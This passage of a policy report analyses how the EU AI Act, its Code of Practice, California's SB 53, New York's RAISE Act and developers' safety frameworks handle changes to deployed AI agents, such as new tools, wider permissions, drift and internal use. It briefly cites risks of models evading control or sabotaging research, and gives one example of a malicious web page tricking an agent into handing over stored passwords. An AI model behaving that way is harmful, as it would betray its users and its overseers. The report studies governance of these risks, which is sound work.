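The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but according to Schnurr, its AI Office was still working on them in June 2026. He recommends that the guidelines list changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, and that they be usable by engineers as well as lawyers. Nannini and colleagues found in early 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and that its help desk called its views on them "only preliminary".

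The Commission has made more progress on defining which systems are high-risk, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring agent into several harmless-looking parts. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either, according to the same summary.

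This could help with the hospital example because it supports considering connected systems together. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft about classification, and considering systems together doesn't necessarily mean that a change to one part counts as a modification of the whole.

### Agents that change while they run

In all the examples so far, a person decides to change something. An agent's behaviour can also change without such a decision, and Nannini and colleagues divide these changes into three kinds.

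The first is behaviour that the provider anticipated. If the hiring agent chooses between a CV reader and a calendar from a documented catalogue of tools, it has not been modified, however often its choices vary. Looking up documents and adapting to information within a session are not modifications either. The provider must have tested these behaviours, documented them and assessed their risks.

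Continuous learning may count as a substantial modification, for example when an agent updates its model weights using recruiters' past decisions. Article 43(4) exempts this if the provider set limits in advance and the agent stays within them. Otherwise, the provider may have to reassess the system.

Gradual drift is the hardest case. Over several months, the hiring agent might build up a memory of which candidates recruiters liked, or combine two permitted tools unexpectedly, with no update or date to mark the change. The law is written for separate events, but these systems adapt continuously. Nannini and colleagues think this conflict is the deepest tension in the current rules. They propose that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and start a review when the difference passes a set threshold.

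They also draw the much stronger conclusion that providers cannot place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market, and they call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". A provider that cannot detect when an agent has drifted from what was assessed cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy and logging.

That is wrong for 2026. Their paper appeared in April, when the duties for hiring systems were not due to apply until 2 August, and it says elsewhere that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. In July, the EU postponed the duties through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*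 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of twelve. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules therefore do not stop a company from selling a hiring agent whose drift nobody can trace.

Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so some will stay outside those rules for longer. Gradual drift in an agent's memory is not clearly a design change.

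The argument is much better as a prediction for new systems after 2027, because a provider probably could not certify an agent's accuracy without being able to tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in testing. But the conclusion covers only drift that cannot be traced. A provider could avoid much of the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each session, fixing its list of tools and keeping the snapshots. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which leaves room to argue about how much drift is tolerable. Nannini and colleagues say that good methods for evaluating such agents do not yet exist, so regulators may have to accept imperfect ones or keep many agents off the market.

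### What deployers must do, and when they become providers

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, and override or stop it. From December 2027, Article 26 will require the retailer, as the deployer, to follow the vendor's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The retailer must also tell its workers and job applicants that it uses the system. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

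Following the instructions is probably the most useful of these duties for controlling tools and permissions. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, the retailer breaches Article 26 by turning approval off, whether or not the change is a substantial modification. If the instructions leave that choice to the retailer, Article 26 adds much less control.

Nannini and colleagues add that a person must be able to step in before an irreversible action, such as sending a payment, if the provider's risk assessment finds that the action would leave an unacceptable risk. They cite a warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

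Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights themselves. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit and insurance systems. They must do the assessment before deployment, update it if relevant elements change, and send the results to a regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and that the duty applies from 2 December 2027. A city council using a hiring agent would be covered, but a private retailer using the same agent to hire shop staff usually would not.

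Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that stays high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the retailer adds the video tool, it may therefore have to carry out the new conformity assessment itself. The vendor must help by providing information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change, so the vendor may not know its help is needed.

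The third situation is the most difficult for general-purpose systems. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot clearly becomes a provider. But if it gives all its staff a general assistant and people in HR start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether the intended purpose has changed. A low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary employers into providers, but with a high one a company could run much of its hiring through a system that nobody has assessed for that use. Article 25 also assumes that somebody chose the new purpose, but an agent might take on a high-risk task while working on a broader goal, without anyone having chosen that task.

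A separate rule determines when someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of the modified version. Commission guidelines set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Connecting tools or changing permissions involves no fine-tuning, so a deployer can greatly change what an agent can do without coming near that threshold.

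### Agents that are not high-risk

Most of the agents in Nannini and colleagues' survey of common uses are not automatically high-risk. The survey classifies a customer-service agent that can process refunds and modify orders as high-risk only if it forms part of decisions on credit or insurance. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and similar practices still apply to such agents, as do the transparency duties in Article 50. People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, and synthetic content must carry a machine-readable mark. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Commission published guidelines on them in July, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026). An agent can meet the disclosure duty by introducing itself as an AI, whatever its refund limit.

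Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law already applies to most agents, because they handle names, emails or financial records. If an organisation has had to assess the effects of its data processing, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires it to carry out a review at least when the risk changes. Giving an agent an administrator credential that exposes every customer's address could well be such a change. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first of its kind in the EU. The authority confirmed that an organisation deploying an agent remains responsible for the personal data the agent processes.

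The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software as well as devices, and its definition of substantial modification is close to the AI Act's. Most of its duties start in December 2027. Draft Commission guidance on the law gives worked examples of software updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that do not, and Schnurr recommends these examples as a model. But the Cyber Resilience Act deals with cybersecurity, and the shop's faulty refunds can happen without an attack. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no advance rule requires general safety in normal operation for agents that are neither high-risk nor built into a physical product.

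Even a high-risk system can change in ways that matter to its users without a new assessment. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out that retraining, recalibration and interface changes may be permissible under the Act and still make what a user has learned about the system out of date. A recruiter who has learned when to distrust the system's ranking may not know that its weaknesses have changed. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change only when it passes a set threshold, because users would soon stop reading notices if they received one for every update.

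### When the number of users matters

Neither the high-risk rules nor Article 50 has a threshold for the number of users or copies, but two other parts of EU law take the number of users into account.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria the Commission can use to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Designation brings extra duties for the model's developer, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The Commission can also consider the model's autonomy and access to tools. The user counts cover the whole market, so a retailer that goes from 20 copies of a model to 200 has almost no effect on them, and any new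 duties would fall on the developer.

Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated as "very large". It must then assess systemic risks every year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The second duty is unusually close to oversight of a deployment decision, because it applies before a new feature goes live, whether or not the feature uses a new model.

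The threshold of 45 million average monthly EU users matters for a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or a search engine, and a tool that only generates answers does not clearly fit either category. The case is stronger for a chatbot that also searches the web. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission was then considering whether to designate it. The extra duties begin only after the Commission formally designates a service, even if the service has already passed the threshold.

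## What must developers of the most capable models reassess or report?

The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, while other rules depend on how capable the underlying model is and apply to the company that built it. The most important capability-based rules in late 2026 are the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each requires the developer to report on a model that has changed enough, and the EU Code gives new tools as an example of such a change. But the developer largely decides what counts as enough, and it is unclear how far the rules apply to models that a company uses only internally.

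### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for meeting these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and the manipulation of whole populations. A night of wrong refunds would be far too small a harm to fall within its scope. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

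The chapter applies to models rather than systems, but it still covers tools and safeguards, because the glossary counts versions of a model with different tools or safeguards as the same model. An appendix also lists sources of risk that developers may need to consider, including access to tools, the ability to run many copies in parallel, the number of users and the level of human oversight. Most kinds of deployment decision therefore appear somewhere in the chapter, though permissions are not mentioned by name.

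Measure 1.2 calls for developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper describe these evaluations as mandatory when specific thresholds for computing power or affordances are crossed, which is firmer than the Code's text, because developers define their own trigger points. The Code lists time, training compute, development stage, user access, computing power at the time of use, and affordances as examples, introduced with "e.g." and joined with "and/or". A developer could decide to test every two months and after each major round of training, but never in response to a new tool. It would have to describe and justify that choice in its safety framework, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

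A full reassessment is a bigger step. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop holding. Under Measure 7.6, the developer has to update the report, and repeat the full assessment behind it, if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include:

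- one of the listed conditions has come true,
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through "access to additional tools" or more computing power per task,
- people are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways, or
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred.

A new tool therefore triggers a duty to reassess or report only if it materially changes the model's affordances. The developer can also argue that its original explanation already allowed for the tool.

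Suppose a developer sells a model that reads web pages and now wants to let it make payments. If the Model Report assumed that the model could not spend money, the explanation probably no longer holds and the developer has to reassess. If the developer expected customers to connect payment tools and tested the model with one, it can reasonably leave the report unchanged. The Code encourages developers to anticipate such uses by requiring evaluations to match the tools and surrounding software they expect people to use. Following this requirement properly would avoid the kind of underestimate that ARC-AGI-3's minimal harness produced.

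A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the reassessment before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. Those cases include changes that customers make, which the developer often cannot see.

The company does not need the AI Office's approval for the change. It sends the AI Office the updated report within five business days of signing it off. It can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A new tool could therefore reach customers before anyone at the AI Office has read the assessment.

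### The six-month update and the Commission's powers

There is also a fixed schedule. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip the update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
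- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one that has already been through the full process.

The first exception is worded more strictly than Measure 7.6 because it omits "materially". Read literally, it no longer applies once a model has one additional tool. The other two exceptions are looser. A developer that releases models frequently may often have a better one due within a month, and the older model may then drop out of the group that needs scheduled updates while thousands of customers still use it.

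To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, a developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. This last condition does not list affordances, although a catch-all about "other reasonable grounds" could cover a model with the same scores and much wider access. A developer working through the list might not think of it.

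The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow it to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show that it meets its binding duties in some other way.

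These powers could significantly affect deployment decisions, because developers must keep a record of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and provide it on request. A decision that a new tool was immaterial should be in that record, but the Commission has to know enough to ask for it.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but computing power used to run the model does not. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the full text.

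The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

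A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every covered developer's report includes basic information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can publish the report on the day of the release, and nobody has to approve it.

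SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that includes how the company decides when a modification is substantial. The law does not make clear whether adding a new tool could count. Its rule for counting computing power mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that a modification means a change to the trained network. But it also defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the software around the network.

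Suppose two large developers each let an existing model control customers' computers. One company's framework counts only retraining as a modification, while the other's also counts new tools that act outside the chat window. Even if their products were identical, only the second company would have to publish a report, and both could be obeying the law.

SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to quietly ignore its published criteria than to openly choose weak ones. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Even for the smallest company in this group, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer can also change its criteria, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

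### New York, and the possibility of a federal law

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law, applied it to fewer developers and reduced its penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

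New York's rules on model changes are almost the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same basic contents for the report on a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the developer's framework must cover when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Kwon and Casper, working from the text as it stood in January 2026, also found that New York requires large developers to register with the state every two years, which California does not.

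Federal action could override both laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department announced on 9 January 2026 that it had set one up. The law firm Alston & Bird expected challenges to the RAISE Act and similar laws soon, and thought a court might be less likely to uphold required disclosure of internal risk assessments than more ordinary disclosures. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one, and under one of its own clauses SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict.

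Members of Congress have written several proposals. One of them, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, draft of 22 July 2026), defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. A federal law with that definition would probably leave out the same everyday harms.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. Kwon and Casper reported in January 2026 that it was with the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces), and it would ban the release of a model whose developer had not complied. But it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. A company that never released its model would arguably still have to cooperate, but the ban would not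 affect it.

### Use inside the company

Developers usually start using a model before their customers can, and some internal models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026), points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

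These models can also have far more access than the versions customers use. As Kwon and Casper describe, a company may let an internal agent read its private code, alter experimental software or start training another model. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and employees with the right permissions can rewrite the standing instructions. So customers may never see the deployment decisions with the largest possible effects.

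Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how the EU and US texts address internal use of AI systems. The texts often leave unclear whether they cover internal use. They mostly require assessments at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Regulators also lack the information to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

#### "Extensively"

Unlike the AI Act, California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use. Both require a large developer's framework to cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can choose to measure use by the number of staff, the number of agents, or how much of its work depends on the model. If three thousand employees use one model to draft emails and thirty researchers use another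 to run ten thousand agents that write training code, the first use is more extensive by number of staff, but the second is more extensive by number of agents.

Kwon and Casper treat the word "extensively" in SB 53 as the threshold that triggers the duties on internal use. The law's wording is a little better than that, because the word affects only the review a company does when deciding to use a model internally. Separate provisions require the company's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and require the company to send summaries of its assessments to the state, however extensive the use is. A company that called its internal use limited could avoid the review, but it should still have to meet the other two requirements.

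#### "Own use"

In the EU, people disagree about whether purely internal models are in scope. The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo thinks this wording can reasonably cover a developer's internal system, and Kwon and Casper, who rely on an earlier version of his work, agree. But that reading alone has little effect, because an internal coding agent is usually not high-risk and the duties on systemic risk apply to models rather than systems. For general-purpose models, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing them on the market.

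Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An internal agent needs tools and permissions to be useful, and adding them makes the model part of a system. Most internal models that do real work would then count as placed on the market and be covered by the Act.

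There are several objections to this reading. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Kwon and Casper do not discuss this exception. A model that summarises staff expenses would almost certainly qualify. A model that writes code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify, because the company could argue that its engineers could do the work without it. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital can guide how courts interpret a law's articles, but it cannot create a duty by itself.

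Another exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models is not scientific research in this sense, which seems right. It is also unclear whether a model is used "in the Union" if it runs in California and only American staff work with it. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the company shares the system's output with its European staff, because a different clause covers output used in the EU.

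The dispute matters most for a model that the developer has never released. If a developer already sells the model in the EU, the systemic-risk duties apply to the model anyway, and the Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use. An internal copy with wider permissions could then be a version the developer has to consider. But the strictest deadline in Measure 7.6 covers only changes that the developer offers on the market. A developer could therefore give an internal agent access to its production servers first and update the report within a reasonable time afterwards.

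#### What regulators receive

Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office will receive only a high-level safety framework for purely internal models, because a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, a Model Report should be due for it too. The Commission or a court would have to settle the point. Until then, a company that takes the narrower view will send only the framework for its purely internal models.

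In California, SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law allows "another reasonable schedule" if the company proposes one in writing, though Kwon and Casper call the requirement quarterly. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets and security but prevents journalists and outside researchers from checking them. The Office does not receive the underlying test results either. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state's law for verifying what a company writes, although SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

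They also describe a circular problem. A regulator can usually demand detailed information only from a company it knows is covered, about a system it knows exists. The regulator may have no reason to ask about an internal system until something goes wrong. New York's register will help regulators identify covered companies, but not their internal systems.

### Ten small changes

All of these rules need a materiality test, and any such test can miss a series of small changes. Suppose a law requires a report whenever a change raises the risk of some serious accident by 5% or more, and a developer makes ten changes in a row that each raise it by 4%. None of these changes requires a report, but the increases compound, so the final risk is about 48% higher than the original (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48). If the chance of the accident was 1% a year at the start, it is now almost 1.5%.

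The obvious remedy is a cumulative test, which compares the current system with the one in the last report. The second change would bring the total rise to 8.2% and trigger a report. The count would then restart, so the fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth changes would also trigger reports, making five in all. If five is too many, a 10% threshold would require reports only after the third, sixth and ninth changes. If the law always used the first assessment as the baseline, every change from the second onwards would require a report at the lower threshold, even when the regulator had just accepted a new assessment.

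Measure 7.6 arguably contains a cumulative test already. A developer must judge whether the explanation in the Model Report still holds, and it cannot do that by comparing this week's model with last week's. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could call each change immaterial in isolation. That would misapply the Code, but the risk is that nobody outside the company would notice. In California, a large developer sets the test in its own framework, so it could choose to assess changes cumulatively or one at a time.

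The six-month update also helps, because it happens even if no single change passes the threshold. But a developer making one change a fortnight could make thirteen before the update was due. If each again raised the risk by 4%, the total rise would be about 67%.

A cumulative test would fix the arithmetic, but practical problems would remain. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe to within 4%. The Code accepts estimates as rough as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer could honestly record "still moderate" ten times.

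The risks from separate changes can also interact. Suppose letting an agent browse the web raises the risk by 1%, and so does giving it stored passwords, but together they raise it by 30% because a malicious page could trick the agent into handing over the passwords. A developer that added up its separate estimates would get about 2% and report nothing. The cumulative test works only if someone tests the whole current system, which takes much more work than estimating the effect of one change. The Astra results showed the same kind of interaction between reasoning effort and harness.

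The developer also may not have a single system to compare. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system can split into many variants for different teams. If ten teams each make one of the 4% changes to their own copy, no copy comes near the threshold, even though the company runs ten systems, each slightly riskier than the one it assessed.

### The case for leaving the judgement to developers

The developer knows its model best and can test a change the same day. It may make dozens of changes a week, most of which would not interest a regulator. The drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, but even 100 people could not usefully read a report on every new tool from every covered company. Important reports would get lost among the trivial ones. Delay can also be dangerous, for example if a developer had to finish a long assessment before it could tighten a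 safeguard.

A fixed legal list of material changes would have problems too. A list from 2023 might have included larger training runs but left out memory settings. "Materially undermined" is vague, but it can cover kinds of change that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research, and that companies have real secrets to protect.

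The main argument against letting a company judge whether its own change is material is that the company benefits from the change. A new tool brings in revenue, while finding it material means weeks of testing. The judgement can also go wrong without commercial pressure. AISI had nothing to sell, but it was still too slow to reconsider its test agents' internet access.

On balance, it makes sense for developers to judge individual changes. The case for letting them also choose the criteria, the baseline and the schedule is much weaker, because a company that controls all three can almost always meet its own standard. The best existing safeguard is the Code's requirement that developers list in advance the conditions under which a safety case would fail, which takes little work. Its value depends on how specific the conditions are. If a Model Report lists "access to payment systems", an engineer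 who wants to add a payment tool knows the company has to reassess, whereas listing only "a significant increase in risk" leaves the decision to the company in almost every case.

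## Who inside companies makes these decisions, and what binds them?

Engineers, product managers and administrators make most deployment decisions, and their own company's rules usually bind them most closely. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which a few senior people apply. Companies that only use the models tend to rely on ordinary IT procedures, and many seem to have given agents new authority before putting safeguards in place.

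### What makes a developer look at a model again?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for the most extreme risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or very large cyberattacks. OpenAI's covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The shop's refunds are far too small to fall under any of the three, but the frameworks show what would lead a developer to reassess a model already in use.

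Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on regular reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal models that it thinks add significantly to certain risks. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research.

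A new tool or credential is not on that list. Access comes into the policy indirectly, because one of its risk thresholds describes AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". Wider permissions could push a system over that threshold. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research belongs in the Risk Report.

Anthropic can also change a safeguard that it has described in a Risk Report. It must track the change and, if it is noteworthy, report it, generally in the next Risk Report, which could be six months away. It should make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes, such as switching off a filter for a weekend of testing.

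At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, see the report afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

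OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering deployment decisions directly. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include a significant change in "the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as significant new features, if the change makes earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Adding a payment tool or disabling a safeguard could meet that description. The examples do not mention permissions or the number of agents. However, the framework does require extra safeguards before large-scale use inside the company of a model with High cyber capability, the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels.

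In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides whether the framework covers a model. The group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but it can only make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision. One critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the framework's attention to internal use but considers the framework not much of a commitment, because OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

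Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties reviews to training. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and checks for material gains in capability after later rounds of training. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The second condition is very close to the wording of the European Code of Practice, but the Code also counts additional tools as a possible reason to reassess. If Google connected a model to a payment system without training it further, the framework would probably not require a new assessment. The company tries to test models with the software and computing effort that people are likely to use, though, which would help if it had foreseen the payment tool.

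Google DeepMind also reviews "high-risk internal deployments" of models that have become good enough at AI research or at evading oversight. These deployments need approval from "the appropriate governance function", whose members the main text does not name. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

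| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | Not a trigger | A trigger if they make earlier reports inapplicable | Not a trigger without a gain in capability |
| Wider permissions | Not a trigger, but access is part of one risk threshold | Not named, but could count as changed conditions | Not named, but could matter for high-risk internal use |
| More agents | Large-scale autonomous research puts an internal model in the Risk Report | Large-scale internal use needs extra safeguards at the High cyber level | One factor in an assessment, not a trigger for one |
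| Disabled safeguards | Reported if noteworthy, generally in the next Risk Report | A trigger if they make earlier reports inapplicable | Reviewed if they materially change a safety case |
| Final approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |

### Can the company change its own rules?

All three companies can rewrite their frameworks without a regulator's approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and its "appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at the new version. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend updates to its framework.

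Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one that lets the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Another reduced the group entitled to see the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

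In an earlier change, made in October 2024, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that it had once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic disclosed this lapse itself and had a decent reason for the change, since a short deadline encourages rushed tests, but a company can't normally respond to missing an external deadline by doubling it.

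Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company had to halt development of any model at the Critical level, the higher of its two danger levels, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and linked to the announcement of the 2025 framework. OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra, but it was still writing the rules for the Critical level while it applied them.

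The law limits this freedom a little. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but Anthropic deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Similarly, OpenAI introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). The penalty therefore probably applies to breaches of the compliance documents. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company is held to it mostly by its board, its staff and concern for its reputation.

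Staff can influence these decisions to some extent by raising concerns. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches anonymously and updates its board on the reports every quarter, and OpenAI has a procedure for raising concerns. Anthropic has also committed to an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. These measures only help where a rule exists, so an employee who sees a colleague give an agent far too much access may have no breach to report.

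### Who gets the version with fewer safeguards?

A developer can offer the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to a small group. Setting these access tiers is a deployment decision. A security company that moves from one tier to another may gain as much as it would from a newly trained model.

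The developers choose the recipients themselves, and their published criteria are broad. In a non-binding 2024 plan, Anthropic intended to vet partners who needed adjusted safeguards. It would consider their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use of the model would be, and this vetting was supposed to compensate for the weaker safeguards. Anthropic's current policy mentions trusted users who are exempt from some of its filters but contains no test for choosing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer does review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

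OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access" among the arguments that can justify a deployment. To make this argument, the company has to show that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence. The framework describes what the vetting should achieve but leaves OpenAI to decide who qualifies. Google DeepMind can skip its full assessment for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers if its governance function accepts the remaining risk.

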